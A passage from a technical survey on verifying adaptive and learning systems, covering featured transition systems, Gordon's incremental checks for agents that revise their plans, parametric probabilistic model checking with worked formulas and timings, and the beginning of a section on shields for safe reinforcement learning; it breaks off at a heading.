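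Much of this comes from one feature of the protocol, which makes the receiver report missing data as soon as it detects the loss. These reports can also get lost, which creates many new combinations. Adding the feature increased the joint model from 16,801 states, about a sixth of the total for separate models, to 917,066, about three quarters of the new total. Joint checking saves little when a feature adds a lot of behaviour that the other versions do not share.

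In the worst case, the joint algorithm takes longer than separate checks, because it must also work out repeatedly whether any valid version satisfies a formula. Its cost has the bound

O(|fts| × 2^(2|F|)),

where |fts| is the size of the graph and |F| the number of features. In Cordy and colleagues' review, the experiments tend to favour the joint algorithm all the same. The choice of tool also matters. Classen and colleagues acknowledge that Spin, with decades of optimisation behind it, generally outperforms their checker. On the file-transfer protocol, Spin explored fewer states on average even though it checked the versions one at a time.

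### Features that change at run time

Checking fixed versions relies on the features staying the same throughout each run, but an adaptive system may change its features as it runs, and its environment may change too. *Model checking adaptive software with featured transition systems* (Cordy, Classen and colleagues, 2013) extends the method to cover both. It divides the features into those of the system, such as whether encryption is on, and those of the environment, such as whether the network is safe. The model's state becomes a triple (s, c, e), where s is the ordinary state, c the system's current features and e the environment's. Each transition specifies how s changes and how c and e may change.

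The main example is a router that receives a message, chooses a route for it and sends it. The router must never send an unencrypted message while the network is unsafe. It can switch encryption on or off, but after choosing a route it must keep its configuration until it is ready for the next message. The network also stays the same between routing and sending.

The requirement is that the router can always protect its messages by reconfiguring itself, whatever the environment does. In symbols, this means

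∃ reconfiguration strategy ∀ environment strategy: the requirement holds.

To check that a condition can hold forever, the algorithm starts with all the triples in which the condition holds. It then removes any triple from which some action and some change in the environment would leave the system with no configuration that keeps it inside the set. It repeats this step until there are no more triples to remove. To check that the system can reach a goal, the algorithm starts with the triples in which the goal is met and repeatedly adds triples from which the system can guarantee that it enters the set.

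Cordy and colleagues call an adaptive system resilient if at least one starting configuration allows it to meet all its requirements. The router can meet its requirement from either starting configuration, for example by switching encryption on whenever a message arrives, so it is resilient. Requirements can also depend on the environment. For example, the requirement that a satellite keep making observations may apply only while its solar panels are undamaged.

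A positive verdict shows only that a good strategy exists, and a learner that chooses configurations by its own criteria may not follow it. If the router learned to switch encryption off to save time, it could send unprotected messages even though the verdict was correct. Designers could limit the learner to choices that the checker has approved, which is the idea behind shields. Alternatively, they could treat the learner's choices as part of the environment, so that the requirement had to hold whatever the learner did. The router would then fail the check, because nothing would stop the learner from disabling encryption at the wrong time.

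The worst-case cost of checking an adaptive system grows with

|S|² × 2^(2|Fₑ|) × 2^|Fₛ|,

where |S| is the number of ordinary states, |Fₑ| the number of environment features and |Fₛ| the number of system features. Each extra environment feature multiplies this bound by four, and each extra system feature doubles it. Cordy and colleagues support the method with proofs and small examples but report no experiments, and the timings for fixed versions are a poor guide because the adaptive algorithm does more work at each step.

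The method also assumes that the system can observe everything relevant and reconfigure itself instantly. Cordy and colleagues warn that partial observation makes the problem much harder and often undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it in every case.

The features themselves must exist before release. Cordy and colleagues point out that this is less restrictive than it sounds, because a system can chain several features together. Designers could make each instruction in a finite basic set a feature and let the system assemble its own programs from them.

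The number of possible changes still limits how much designers can prepare for. L's table has eight filled cells, and each could hold any of three next states, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 possible tables. One of Gordon's 45-state plans has up to 540 cells, which gives a number of possible tables nearly 900 digits long. For a plan of that size, designers would have to select the changes they expect, and the agent would need a new check for any unsafe change they did not select.

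## How quickly can a system be checked again after it has learned?

When a learning step changes only a small part of a plan, most of the previous check may still be valid. If one cell changes in the table of one of Gordon's 45-state plans, at most 2,025 of the 1,093,500 entries in the product of three such plans can change. An incremental check covers only what the change could have affected. Gordon developed several of these checks, all of which work only if the plans satisfied the property before the change. An agent therefore has to undo or repair any violation before it learns anything else.

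### Updating the product

A general change gives one agent a new next state for one current state and one joint action. If the agents keep separate plans, the checker first carries the change over to the stored product:

1. List the joint states that contain the changed agent's current state.
2. In each of them, look up the entry for the changed joint action. If another agent's plan does not allow that action there, leave the entry empty.
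3. Otherwise, replace the changed agent's part of the next joint state and keep the other agents' parts.

Suppose L learns to stay in TRANSMITTING after the action drt. L is in TRANSMITTING in the joint states CRT, CDT, DRT and DDT. Rover I cannot receive in CDT or DDT, so their entries for drt stay empty. In CRT and DRT, the entry changes from DDR to DDT. The checker examines 4 of the product's 144 entries for this update.

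Building the product from scratch takes time proportional to

(number of joint states) × (number of joint actions) × (number of agents).

The update does not have to go through the joint actions or the states of the changed plan, which reduces the work by a factor of 540 for three 45-state plans and 12 joint actions. But the checker has to keep the whole product in memory between changes.

### Searching from the change

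The checker still has to search the updated product. For an invariance property, it can begin where the change took effect:

1. Take as starting points the affected joint states that the previous search marked as reachable.
2. From each starting point, follow only the changed action. Report a violation if the property forbids that action.
3. If the action leads to a state without a mark, search onwards from there as in a full check. If the state already has a mark, stop, because the earlier search tested everything beyond it.

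In the example, the search starts from CRT and DRT and follows drt to DDT, an unmarked state where P1 fails. The only other new state is CDT. A full check would visit eight states and test every action in each.

Gordon describes this check as sound and complete for invariance properties. Its completeness depends on up-to-date marks, but the algorithm as printed does not clear a state's mark when a change makes that state unreachable. Suppose drt instead takes L from TRANSMITTING to PAUSING. P1 still holds and the machines can no longer reach DDR, but DDR keeps its mark. If L later learns to transmit in RECEIVING while F and I deliver, the checker will start from DDR and report a violation that cannot happen. This errs on the side of caution, and an occasional full search would refresh the marks.

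In the worst case, the incremental search takes as long as a full one, because a single new transition can make a large unexplored part of the product reachable.

### Response properties after a general change

For a response property, the checker updates the product of the plans and the automaton for the negated property in the same way. It again starts from the affected states, but it has to clear all the old marks, because a new transition between two already searched states can put old actions in a new order and close a cycle in which the response never comes. The nested search for such cycles therefore has to run again on everything reachable from the change.

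This method is sound for response properties, because a change can affect only what happens after it. It is not sound for properties that look backwards, such as "every delivery comes after a collection".

It is also not complete for the First-Response properties that Gordon used, which require a response only to the first trigger in a run. A search that starts in the middle of a run does not detect earlier triggers, so it may raise a false alarm about a later one. Gordon considers such alarms useful in her setting because they would reveal violations of the full response property. Her experiments produced no such false alarms.

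### Testing only the new actions

The checker can work much faster when learning widens the condition of an existing transition in a single plan or a shared joint plan. The change makes no new states reachable, so the checker only has to look at the actions that the transition newly accepts.

For an invariance property, the change is safe if the plan could never reach the transition's starting state, or if none of the new actions is forbidden. This test is sound and complete.

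The test for a response property has two cases:

- If all the old actions on the transition were responses, some run may have relied on the transition for its response. The new actions must then all be responses too, and none of them may be a trigger.
- If at least one old action was not a response, a run could already take this transition without responding. Because the old plan satisfied the property, any response still due had to come later. The new actions therefore need not be responses, but none of them may be a trigger.

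This test is sound but incomplete. Suppose the three machines share one joint plan and the learner adds the action crp to the transition from CRR to DRT. The test rejects the change because L pauses in crp but receives in both old actions on that transition, crr and drr. But every cycle in the plan still passes through DRR or DDR, where L can only receive, so P2 holds and the rejection is a false alarm. The test also rejects every new trigger, even one that always gets its response.

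Neither test works when agents keep separate plans, because widening a condition in one plan can create a new transition in the product.

The table compares the methods.

| Change and property | Method | Sound | Complete | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General change, invariance | Search from the change | Yes | Yes, if the marks are current | Same as a full check |
| General change, response | Search from the change | Yes | Not for First-Response | Same as a full check |
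| Widened condition, invariance | Test the new actions | Yes | Yes | New actions × forbidden actions |
| Widened condition, response | Test the new actions | Yes | No | Old actions × responses + new actions × (triggers + responses) |

The amount of computation in the last two rows does not depend on the number of states. With 12 joint actions, the response test needs at most 288 comparisons, whereas the full search may have to go through the product's table thousands of times.

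### Gordon's timings

Gordon compared these methods with full checks on teams of three agents with 12 joint actions. Each agent's plan had 25 or 45 states. She used five invariance properties and five response properties, with six trials for each, so every average covers 30 runs. In each run, she tested the competing methods on the same randomly generated plans and the same random change. The agents had separate plans in the tests of general changes and a joint plan in the tests of widened conditions.

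The table gives the average processor time in seconds. It has separate rows for updating the product and checking it because some combined totals in her results do not equal the sum of their parts.

| Task | Full, 25 states | Incremental, 25 states | Full, 45 states | Incremental, 45 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General change: product for invariance | 0.031594 | 0.000206 | 0.192774 | 0.000617 |
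| General change: invariance check | 0.024877 | 0.000169 | 0.211851 | 0.000528 |
| General change: product for response | 0.097262 | 0.000574 | 0.587496 | 0.001786 |
| General change: response check | 0.024062 | 0.009011 | 0.183409 | 0.090824 |
| Widened condition: invariance, new actions only | 0.023500 | 0.000001 | 0.205082 | 0.000002 |
| Widened condition: response, search from the change | 96.4954 | 94.6607 | 2,870.08 | 2,423.55 |
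| Widened condition: response, new actions only | 96.4954 | 0.000007 | 2,870.08 | 0.000006 |

After a general change, the incremental invariance check was about 150 times as fast as the full check with 25-state plans and about 400 times as fast with 45-state plans. The advantage grew because the incremental check took only three times as long with the larger plans, while the full check took more than eight times as long.

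For response properties, updating the product saved much more time than searching incrementally from the change. With 45-state plans, updating the product was over 300 times as fast as building a new one, but the incremental search was only twice as fast as a full search.

The largest difference came from widened conditions and response properties. With 45-state plans, the full check took about 2,871 seconds including the product, while the test of new actions took six millionths of a second. Gordon describes this as a half-billion-fold speed-up. Searching from the change took about 2,424 seconds, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the full check.

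The half-billion figure compares two different tasks. The full check listed every violation, an average of 12,553 per run, and started another nested search at each bad state it found. The test of new actions only accepts or rejects the change. A full check that stopped at the first violation would give the agent the same decision and could finish much sooner after a harmful change. Gordon did not report timings for that version.

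### False alarms

The test of new actions gained its speed by allowing wrong rejections. In the runs on response properties, 33% of its predictions were false alarms for 25-state plans and 50% for 45-state plans.

It rejected 22 of the 30 changes (73%) at each size. If the false-alarm percentages refer to all 30 runs, 10 of the 22 rejected changes were harmless at the smaller size, and 15 of the 22 were harmless in the larger, 45-state plans.

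Gordon argues that the speed of the test makes up for much of this, because an agent can try many changes in less time than one full check would take. The argument holds if many different changes would serve the agent equally well. But the test always gives the same answer for the same change in the same plan, so if the agent's new surroundings require an action that counts as a trigger, trying again will not get that action accepted.

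When the fast test rejects a change, Gordon suggests running a slower search from that change. This removes the false alarms and allows new triggers, and changes that pass the fast test are still checked quickly. At the rejection rate in her experiments, though, nearly three-quarters of the changes would need the slower search.

### How far the timings apply to other systems

Gordon's way of generating plans probably favoured the incremental invariance check. She filled most of the table cells, so the machines could move from almost any state to many others. In such a plan, the first search marks most of the states, and a later search from the change soon reaches a marked one. A plan with fewer transitions may have large unmarked regions that a single change can make reachable. She also tested sparse plans but published those results in a separate technical report.

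She made the initial plans correct by blocking every forbidden action or, for response properties, every trigger. The response properties therefore held at the start because no trigger could occur. In the rovers' plans, however, F delivers repeatedly and L has to keep responding. The false-alarm rate might be higher or lower in plans like these.

None of the general changes caused a violation, so those timings show how quickly the checker can approve a harmless change, but not how long it takes to find a fault.

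The absolute times come from a Sun Ultra 10 workstation, and a modern computer would be far faster. The relative times are more informative, but they were measured only for one change at a time, in products of at most 91,125 joint states, without probabilities or deadlines. The evidence is strongest for invariance properties, where a sound and nearly complete check took a small fraction of the time a full check took. For response properties, an agent had to choose between a fast test with many false alarms and a search that sometimes saved little time.

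### Incremental checking after edits

Gordon's methods are faster because they handle only certain changes and properties. An earlier algorithm, which Sokolsky and Smolka presented in *Incremental Model Checking in the Modal Mu-Calculus* (1994), handles a wider range of both. They believed it was the first incremental algorithm for model checking. It accepts any set of added and deleted transitions, and it can handle added and deleted states with almost no extra work.

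The modal mu-calculus is a logic that defines properties through recursive equations. The algorithm covers a large part of it, including the branching-time properties that a deletion can break.

The algorithm records whether each part of the property is true in each state, and how these values depend on one another. After an edit, it updates the values that the edit affects directly, then the values that depend on them.

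Cycles make rechecking harder. Suppose a plan has two states, A and B, and its only transition leads from A to B. The property is that the plan can run forever, which is false in both states. An engineer then adds a transition from B back to A. The property is now true in both states, since the plan can alternate between them. But the recorded value for each state depends on the value for the other, and both are false, so only passing on changes would leave them false.

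Sokolsky and Smolka solve this with provisional assumptions:

1. Update the dependencies and the values that the edit changes directly.
2. Where the edit may have created a cycle of this kind, assume that one of the values on it has changed.
3. Pass on the effects of that assumption.
4. Check whether the other values now support the assumption. If they do not, reverse it and its effects.
5. Continue until no value changes.

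Sokolsky and Smolka prove that their algorithm for rechecking an edited system gives the same result as a full check, so it adds no false alarms. The time it takes grows only with the size of the edit in the best case, but with the size of the whole system in the worst case, as in a full check. They also prove that the worst-case time of any algorithm that keeps no global information between edits must depend on the size of the system, because one added transition can change which states are reachable throughout it.

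Two of their examples show how much the checking time can vary. They first checked a scheduler made of identical processes in a ring for deadlock, a state with no way forward. They then removed the transition that starts the first process, which left the scheduler stuck in its initial state. An incremental check found this deadlock in 0.01 seconds for every ring size from 2 to 10 processes. A non-incremental check of the original ten-process scheduler took 18.65 seconds.

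The other example was a long chain of states ending in a deadlock, extended by one transition. The algorithm made a wrong assumption at the end of the chain, passed its effects back to the start, and then had to reverse them along the whole chain. Rechecking took about 75% longer than the first check. An agent in the field might be unable to determine which kind of change it has just made, so it would have to allow time for the slow case.

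Gordon points out that the algorithm works on a single transition system and does not cover teams in which one agent changes its own plan. Her product update could fill this gap by turning that agent's change into a list of changed joint transitions that the algorithm could take as input. Neither paper tests this combination.

### The cost of a long series of changes

For an agent that learns for months, the total time for all its checks may matter more than the time for any single one. Research on graph algorithms offers bounds on such totals. The simplest problem is to report when a graph first contains a cycle, starting from an empty graph and adding one edge at a time. If the final graph has m edges and no more than m nodes, running a standard search again after each edge takes a total time of roughly m². *An Improved Algorithm for Incremental Cycle Detection and Topological Ordering*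 (2018) reduces the expected total to roughly m^(4/3). The largest product in Gordon's experiments has about 10⁶ table entries, and for a graph with that many edges, these terms come to about 10¹² and 10⁸ steps.

A checker for response properties must find which bad states lie on a cycle. *Almost-Linear Time Algorithms for Incremental Graphs* (2023) gives a way to do this by tracking strongly connected components, which are groups of states that can all reach one another. A reachable bad state lies on a cycle if its group contains another state or if it has a transition to itself. The method's total time grows only slightly faster than the number of edges.

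These bounds apply to graphs that only gain edges, whereas a general change to a plan also removes the old transition. They also limit the total time across all updates, so a single update can still be slow. They are mathematical results and do not show how a working model checker would perform.

### Recent work on incremental checking

Three decades after Sokolsky and Smolka's algorithm, many verification tools still start again after every change. *Efficient SAT-Based Bounded Model Checking of Evolving Systems* (Andrews, Sotoudeh and Barrett, 2025) reports that current SAT-based tools take as long to re-check a slightly modified design as to check it from scratch. These tools express whether a system can break a property as a logical formula, then look for values that make the formula true. In bounded model checking, the formula covers runs up to a fixed length. The paper proposes a faster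 technique for designs that change in small steps.

Engineers who model systems in SysML, a graphical language, have the same problem. *Incremental and Formal Verification of SysML Models* presents algorithms that determine which earlier proofs remain valid after a change to the model. But *Enabling Incremental SysML Model Verification* (2025) notes that an existing incremental tool, TTool, still needs a person to select parts of the model that are small enough to check. A system that learns while it runs could not wait for someone to do this after each change.

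Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues (2026) re-check program code directly in *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties*. They divide a program according to its grammatical structure, so that after an edit their tool needs to process only the part whose meaning the edit affects. The programs are in a subset of C, and programmers can annotate them with conditions that should hold at particular points.

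On fully annotated programs, the tool was faster than a complete re-check. Without annotations, it has to follow the program's statements in order, and the savings ranged from significant to what Bianculli and colleagues call "striking", depending partly on where in the program the change occurred. The researchers mention verification during operation as a possible use, but point out that the re-check would then have to meet strict time limits.

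Sometimes the property changes as well as the system. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025) defines a common format for verification tasks. It allows but does not require a tool to keep results from one check to the next, because an abstraction that could prove the old property may be too weak for the new one.

The 2026 work closest to Gordon's loop is *Learning to Formulate*, which comes from hardware and software design. An AI agent develops a design in steps, and a verifier checks each step before the agent continues. The verifier records which earlier results each proof depends on, so after a change it re-checks only the altered parts and everything that depends on them. For a five-step matrix multiplication design, this reduced logic solver queries at the last step from 92 to 27 and made checking 2.51 times as fast.

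Keeping old proofs is sound only if the record of dependencies is complete and free of circular reasoning, and the verifier re-checks every affected part. If the record leaves out a dependency, the verifier may keep a proof that no longer holds. The speed-up is also modest compared with Gordon's, but it comes from proofs about a realistic design instead of searches through random automata.

A system can also do without incremental methods if its model is small enough. The adaptation manager in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) uses the probabilistic model checker PRISM to recheck its current plan before each episode of operation. If the plan still meets every requirement under the latest conditions, the manager keeps it; otherwise, it looks for another.

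## What can be computed in advance when the system learns probabilities?

Many adaptive systems keep the same plans, states and transitions and learn only numbers, such as how often a service fails, how long a reply takes or how heavy the load is. For example, L might learn that its transmissions to Earth get through 90% of the time in clear weather and 80% of the time in a dust storm. These probabilities cannot affect whether P1 or P2 holds, but they can cause L to violate a requirement such as "at least 97% of transmissions eventually succeed". Because the structure stays fixed, a checker can do much of its work before release, while the probabilities are still unknown.

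### Checking again after each new estimate

The most direct method is to run a probabilistic model checker again whenever an estimate changes. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, set out this method. They distinguish the specification S, which describes what the software does, from the domain assumptions D, which describe how its environment behaves. With R for the requirements, the software is correct if

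S, D ⊨ R.

This can stop being true although nobody has touched the software, because the environment no longer behaves as D assumes.

One example is a medical-assistance application. A patient can request an alarm, or the application can send the patient's data to an analysis service. Depending on the result, the application raises an alarm, changes the patient's drugs or does nothing. The model is a Markov chain in which 12% of analysis results lead to an alarm.

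| Service | Failure rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| Analysis | 0.0015 | 9.3 |
| Drug change | 0.0012 | 0.1 |

There are three requirements:

- The probability that an alarm failure follows a call to the analysis service is at most 0.005.
- The probability that any service ever fails during the system's lifetime is at most 0.14.
- The expected cost of handling a request is at most 10.

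The application then runs a loop:

1. Monitor the services and update their estimated failure rates. Calinescu and colleagues use Bayesian learning, which combines an earlier estimate with new observations.
2. Run the model checker on the model with the new estimates.
3. If a requirement fails, check other combinations of services and choose one that meets every requirement.
4. Switch to that combination and continue monitoring.

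An alarm failure follows an analysis if the analysis works, its result calls for an alarm and the alarm then fails. If x is the failure rate of the alarm service and y that of the analysis service, the probability is

(1 − y) × 0.12 × x.

The initial values give 0.0048, just under the limit of 0.005. The requirement fails once x rises above about 0.0417, so the application can tolerate only a small deterioration in the alarm service. In Calinescu and colleagues' scenario, the monitor detects such a rise, the checker finds the violation, and the application switches to a different alarm service.

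The checker can also detect a violation before it occurs in the runs the requirement covers. If an alarm requested directly by a patient fails, the estimate of x rises. The first requirement may then fail in the updated model, even though no alarm has yet failed after an analysis. Calinescu and colleagues call this a predicted violation. A monitor that only compared actual runs with the requirement could not detect the violation until alarms had failed after an analysis.

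The researchers tried the approach with PRISM on power management, data-centre resource allocation and systems built from outside services. They report acceptable overheads for small and medium-sized systems, but larger systems need a faster way to repeat the check.

### Replacing the search with a formula

In *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2011), Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli proposed doing the slow part of the computation once, before release. Their method, parametric model checking, treats the unknown probabilities as variables. The checker derives a formula for the property in terms of these variables, and at run time the system only has to insert the current estimates.

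Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and the system retries after a failure with probability r. It can adjust r but not p. Let f be the probability that the request eventually succeeds. The first attempt either succeeds or fails, and if the system then retries, it is back where it started. So

f = p + (1 − p) · r · f,

which gives

f = p / (1 − (1 − p)r).

With r = 0.8 and p = 0.9, overall success is 0.978, which meets a requirement of 0.97. If the monitor finds that p has dropped to 0.8, overall success falls to 0.952 and the system no longer meets the requirement. Raising r to 0.9 brings overall success back up to 0.976. The system could also solve the formula for r, which shows that any value above about 0.876 would be enough.

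Extra retries increase the expected number of attempts per request, which is 1/(1 − (1 − p)r). At p = 0.8, this number rises from 1.19 to 1.22 when r goes from 0.8 to 0.9. A second requirement could limit it, and the checker could derive the formula for that requirement in advance too.

Larger models need a systematic procedure. Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi, in *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time*, divide the states into final states, which the system never leaves, and the rest. The matrix Q holds the probabilities of moving between non-final states, and the matrix R the probabilities of moving from a non-final state to a final one. (This R has nothing to do with the requirements above.) The probabilities of ending in each final state are then the entries of

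B = (I − Q)⁻¹ R,

where I is the identity matrix.

In the retry example, the non-final states are "trying" and "failed", and the final states are "success" and "given up". Q has the rows (0, 1 − p) and (r, 0), and R has the rows (p, 0) and (0, 1 − r). Inverting I − Q introduces the denominator 1 − (1 − p)r, and the first entry of B is the formula for f. The same approach also gives expected costs and the probability of finishing within a given number of steps.

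### What the two phases cost

Deriving the formula is the slow part. If a model has t non-final states, c of them have unknown probabilities and each state has τ outgoing transitions on average, one of the algorithms that Filieri and colleagues give takes time proportional to

τᶜ × t³.

With five transitions per state, each extra state with unknown probabilities multiplies this bound by five. The method therefore suits models in which only a small part can vary.

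A second algorithm, which solves a system of linear equations, did better in practice than this bound suggests. On randomly generated models with 100 states and up to 45 unknown probabilities, it never took more than five minutes. The general-purpose equation solver in Maple, a mathematics program, took more than four hours in the worst case. PARAM, an earlier tool for the same task, took up to five hours for some models with ten unknowns, and always more than five hours when such models had more than 80 states.

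To measure the second phase, the researchers generated 128 Markov chains with 50 to 500 states and about 40 unknown probabilities each. They compared the time to evaluate the formula with the time two probabilistic model checkers, PRISM and MRMC, took to check the same property. The checkers' running times rose quickly as the models grew. Evaluating the formula was orders of magnitude faster and took almost the same time at every size, because the length of the formula depends mostly on the number of unknowns.

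These timings come from random models in which only four states had unknown probabilities. They are good evidence that a formula is quick to evaluate, but a model with many more such states might have no usable formula.

### A formula on a small device

Filieri and colleagues also applied the method to a wireless sensor network. A sensor joining the network must keep its radio on until it synchronises with the host, which drains its battery. The host sends communication schedules in rounds. Longer gaps between rounds usually save energy overall, but joining then uses more energy, especially when messages are often lost.

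If T is the time between rounds in milliseconds and p the probability that a sensor receives a schedule, the expected time with the radio on during start-up is

(T − 855p + 1035p² − 1000p³) / p³

milliseconds. The formula uses worst-case radio times for each state. The requirement is that the total stays below ten seconds, with T as large as possible.

At p = 0.8, a gap of 5.6 seconds gives a start-up time of 9.9 seconds, which meets the requirement. At p = 0.6, the same gap gives 24 seconds. Solving the formula for T shows that the gap would have to shrink to about 2.5 seconds to meet the requirement.

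The sensors have an 8 MHz processor and 10 kilobytes of memory, so they could not run a model checker. They can evaluate the formula in under a millisecond.

### Which estimate matters most

A formula also shows how strongly a property depends on each unknown. The derivative ∂f/∂p gives the approximate change in f for a small change in p. Filieri and colleagues call this sensitivity analysis and use it to help a system decide what to repair first.

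They illustrate it with a web application that must handle at least 99.9% of requests successfully. The unknowns are the probability that the server is unavailable, the failure probabilities of the file server and the database, and the probabilities that each of two caches already holds the requested data. For one set of values, the derivatives are:

| Unknown | Value | Effect on the success probability |
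|---|---|---|
| Server unavailable | 0.01 | −0.972 |
| File server fails | 0.05 | −0.450 |
| Database fails | 0.05 | −0.100 |
| File cache holds the data | 0.35 | +0.035 |
| Data cache holds the data | 0.30 | +0.007 |

Filieri and colleagues conclude that the system should give priority to the server's availability, for instance by running more copies of the server. But with the values inserted, their formula gives a success probability of 0.962, and a server that was always available would raise it only to 0.972. The file server contributes more to the shortfall because its failure probability is five times as high, which also leaves more room for improvement. They do warn that sensitivity takes no account of which changes are feasible. A repair program would need to compare the results of the changes it can make.

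### What the formula leaves out

Designers have to decide before release which probabilities may vary. If a new service joins the system or a transition missing from the model appears, the formula computed in advance no longer applies.

Some properties are also harder to compute in advance. Filieri and colleagues give the example of a requirement that no more than 10% of runs reach a state from which the risk of an error exceeds 0.95. Which states those are depends on the unknown probabilities, so the checker can't identify them in advance. The method can handle such nested properties by adding three variables per state to switch parts of the model on or off at run time, but it is then practical only for fairly small models.

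The tool derives its formulas with exact fractions, but a running program normally uses floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors. Two algebraically equal versions of a long formula can then give different results, so the tool rewrites the formula to reduce the error before producing code.

### When the estimates are wrong

A correct formula can still give a wrong verdict if its inputs are wrong. With r = 0.8, the retry system meets its 0.97 requirement only if p is at least 0.866. Suppose the system estimates p from its last 100 attempts. If the true value is 0.9, there is a 12% chance that 86 or fewer attempts succeed and the system reports a violation that does not exist. If the true value is 0.8, there is a 5% chance that 87 or more succeed and the system misses a real violation.

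A longer record reduces this noise but makes the system slower to notice a change. Say a Bayesian estimate of 0.9 carries the weight of 100 earlier attempts when p suddenly drops to 0.8. If exactly 80% of the new attempts succeed, the estimate after n of them is

(90 + 0.8n) / (100 + n).

The estimate takes 52 attempts to fall below 0.866, or 514 if the earlier estimate carries the weight of 1,000 attempts. Until then, the checker keeps approving a system that breaks its requirement. Giving recent observations more weight shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

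A confidence interval makes the uncertainty part of the verdict. After 90 successes in 100 attempts, a standard 95% interval for p (Wilson's) runs from 0.826 to 0.945. The formula rises steadily with p, so it is enough to evaluate it at the two ends:

| Observations | Interval for p | Overall success with r = 0.8 | Verdict at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 0.826 to 0.945 | 0.959 to 0.988 | Undecided |
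| 900 of 1,000 | 0.880 to 0.917 | 0.973 to 0.982 | Passes |

The single estimate of 0.9 would have passed in both rows. In the first row, the system could wait for more data or immediately raise r to 0.9, which gives an overall success of at least 0.979 across the whole interval. If p really is 0.9, raising r adds only about one extra attempt per hundred requests.

An interval Markov chain extends the idea to models without a convenient formula. It gives each transition a range of probabilities, and the checker computes the lowest and highest probability that the property holds within these ranges. If the same unknown appears on several transitions, a simple interval model lets it take a different value on each. The bounds are still safe but can be too wide, so the checker may reject a configuration that meets the requirement.

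A tool can also divide the possible values of the unknown probabilities into boxes before release and try to work out whether the property holds or fails throughout each box. At run time, the system looks up the boxes that its confidence intervals cover. Filieri and colleagues point out that some boxes may stay undecided and that the work generally grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

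The resulting guarantee is statistical. A 95% interval misses the true value about one time in 20, so a system that computes 1,000 of them will miss about 50 times on average. With five unknown probabilities, each with its own 95% interval, the chance that all five intervals contain the true values could be as low as 75%. Using 99% intervals raises that chance to at least 95%, but they are wider, so reaching a verdict takes more data.

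*Reliability of Run-Time Quality-of-Service Evaluation Using Parametric Model Checking* (Su, Rosenblum and Tamburrelli, 2016) studies this problem for parametric formulas, and *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) cites earlier work on verification with confidence intervals.

### Errors that more data do not remove

Confidence intervals cover errors in the estimated probabilities but not errors in the model's assumptions. The retry formula assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Suppose the service instead works perfectly 90% of the time and spends the other 10% in long outages. With r = 0.8, a request made during an outage produces five failed attempts on average before the system gives up, so the monitor would measure p as about 0.64. With more data, the interval around p would become very narrow, and the formula would correctly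 give an overall success of 0.90. Raising r to 0.9 would leave overall success at 0.90, because the extra retries during an outage would fail too. But the formula would predict a rise to about 0.95. The designers would have to add the outage to the model as a separate state.

A monitor may also be unable to observe individual attempts. If it records only that 95.2% of requests eventually succeed, p = 0.8 with r = 0.8 and p = 0.9 with r = 0.55 fit the data equally well, and more observations of the same kind can't distinguish them. If r is known, the system can solve the formula for p. Otherwise it needs other evidence, such as the number of attempts or an earlier estimate. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) is about estimating a model's parameters from observations of the whole system.

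If designers have no reliable estimate for part of the environment, they can treat that part as an opponent that makes the worst possible choices. They then check a stochastic game, which is a Markov decision process with more than one player. The review *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) reports that researchers have used such games to represent worst-case assumptions about a cloud system's environment. A requirement that holds in the game holds for every behaviour the opponent could choose. However, the system may have to prepare for behaviour that almost never occurs.

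### Reusing results when the system has choices

The formulas above apply to Markov chains. If the system can choose between actions, the model is a Markov decision process, and its best policy may change with the probabilities. L might do best to transmit through a light storm and wait out a heavy one. A formula for the highest achievable probability would then have to compare the policies, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of states.

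Incremental checking is an alternative, as it is for plans without probabilities. In *Incremental Quantitative Verification for Markov Decision Processes* (2011), Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu divide the model into strongly connected components and store a result for each. When a probability changes, the checker recalculates the results for the component that contains it and for any component that can lead there. The other components keep their old results because the system cannot reach the changed probability from them.

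For example, suppose a request first fetches a record and then sends it, with a separate retry loop for each step. Both loops have p = 0.9 and r = 0.8, so each succeeds with probability 0.978 and the whole request with probability 0.957. If fetching becomes less reliable, the checker can keep the 0.978 for sending and recalculate only the fetch loop. If sending becomes less reliable, it has to recalculate the send loop and then update the result for the whole request.

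*Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* reports that one version of this technique cut re-verification time by up to two orders of magnitude. The saving depends on the model's structure. If all the states belong to one large component, any change means recalculating everything. Filieri and colleagues therefore object that the technique cannot guarantee how long a check will take. However, it does not require designers to choose in advance which probabilities may vary.

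*Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, extends the approach to changes that add or remove states. One of the paper's models describes Zeroconf, a protocol that lets devices joining a local network choose their own addresses. Before claiming an address, a device sends a number of messages to check whether another device is using it. Changing that number changes the structure of the model. The researchers' program rebuilds only the affected part, then starts its search for the best policy from the previous best one.

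In tests on series of related models, the total time for building the largest Zeroconf models, with 3.0 to 5.8 million states, fell from 854 to 314 seconds, and the time for checking them fell from 9,334 to 4,218 seconds. Building time fell most on another benchmark, from 4,376 to 358 seconds, but checking time for that benchmark fell only from 696 to 683 seconds. For one series of small Zeroconf models, the incremental check was slightly slower than the ordinary one.

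## Can a model checker limit what a learner may do before it starts?

Reinforcement learning can change an agent's policy after every reward, which may leave no time to check each new policy. Designers can avoid these checks by computing in advance which actions are safe in each state and letting the learner choose only among those. A component called a shield enforces this limit while the system runs. Researchers proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, programs that respond continually to their surroundings. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted them to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

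The designers supply a property and an abstract model of the environment. The model can leave out rewards, probabilities and anything else that doesn't affect safety, but it must allow every safety-relevant event that could really happen. The property must be a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. In the rover example, P1 is a safety property but P2 is not.

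### Computing the safe states

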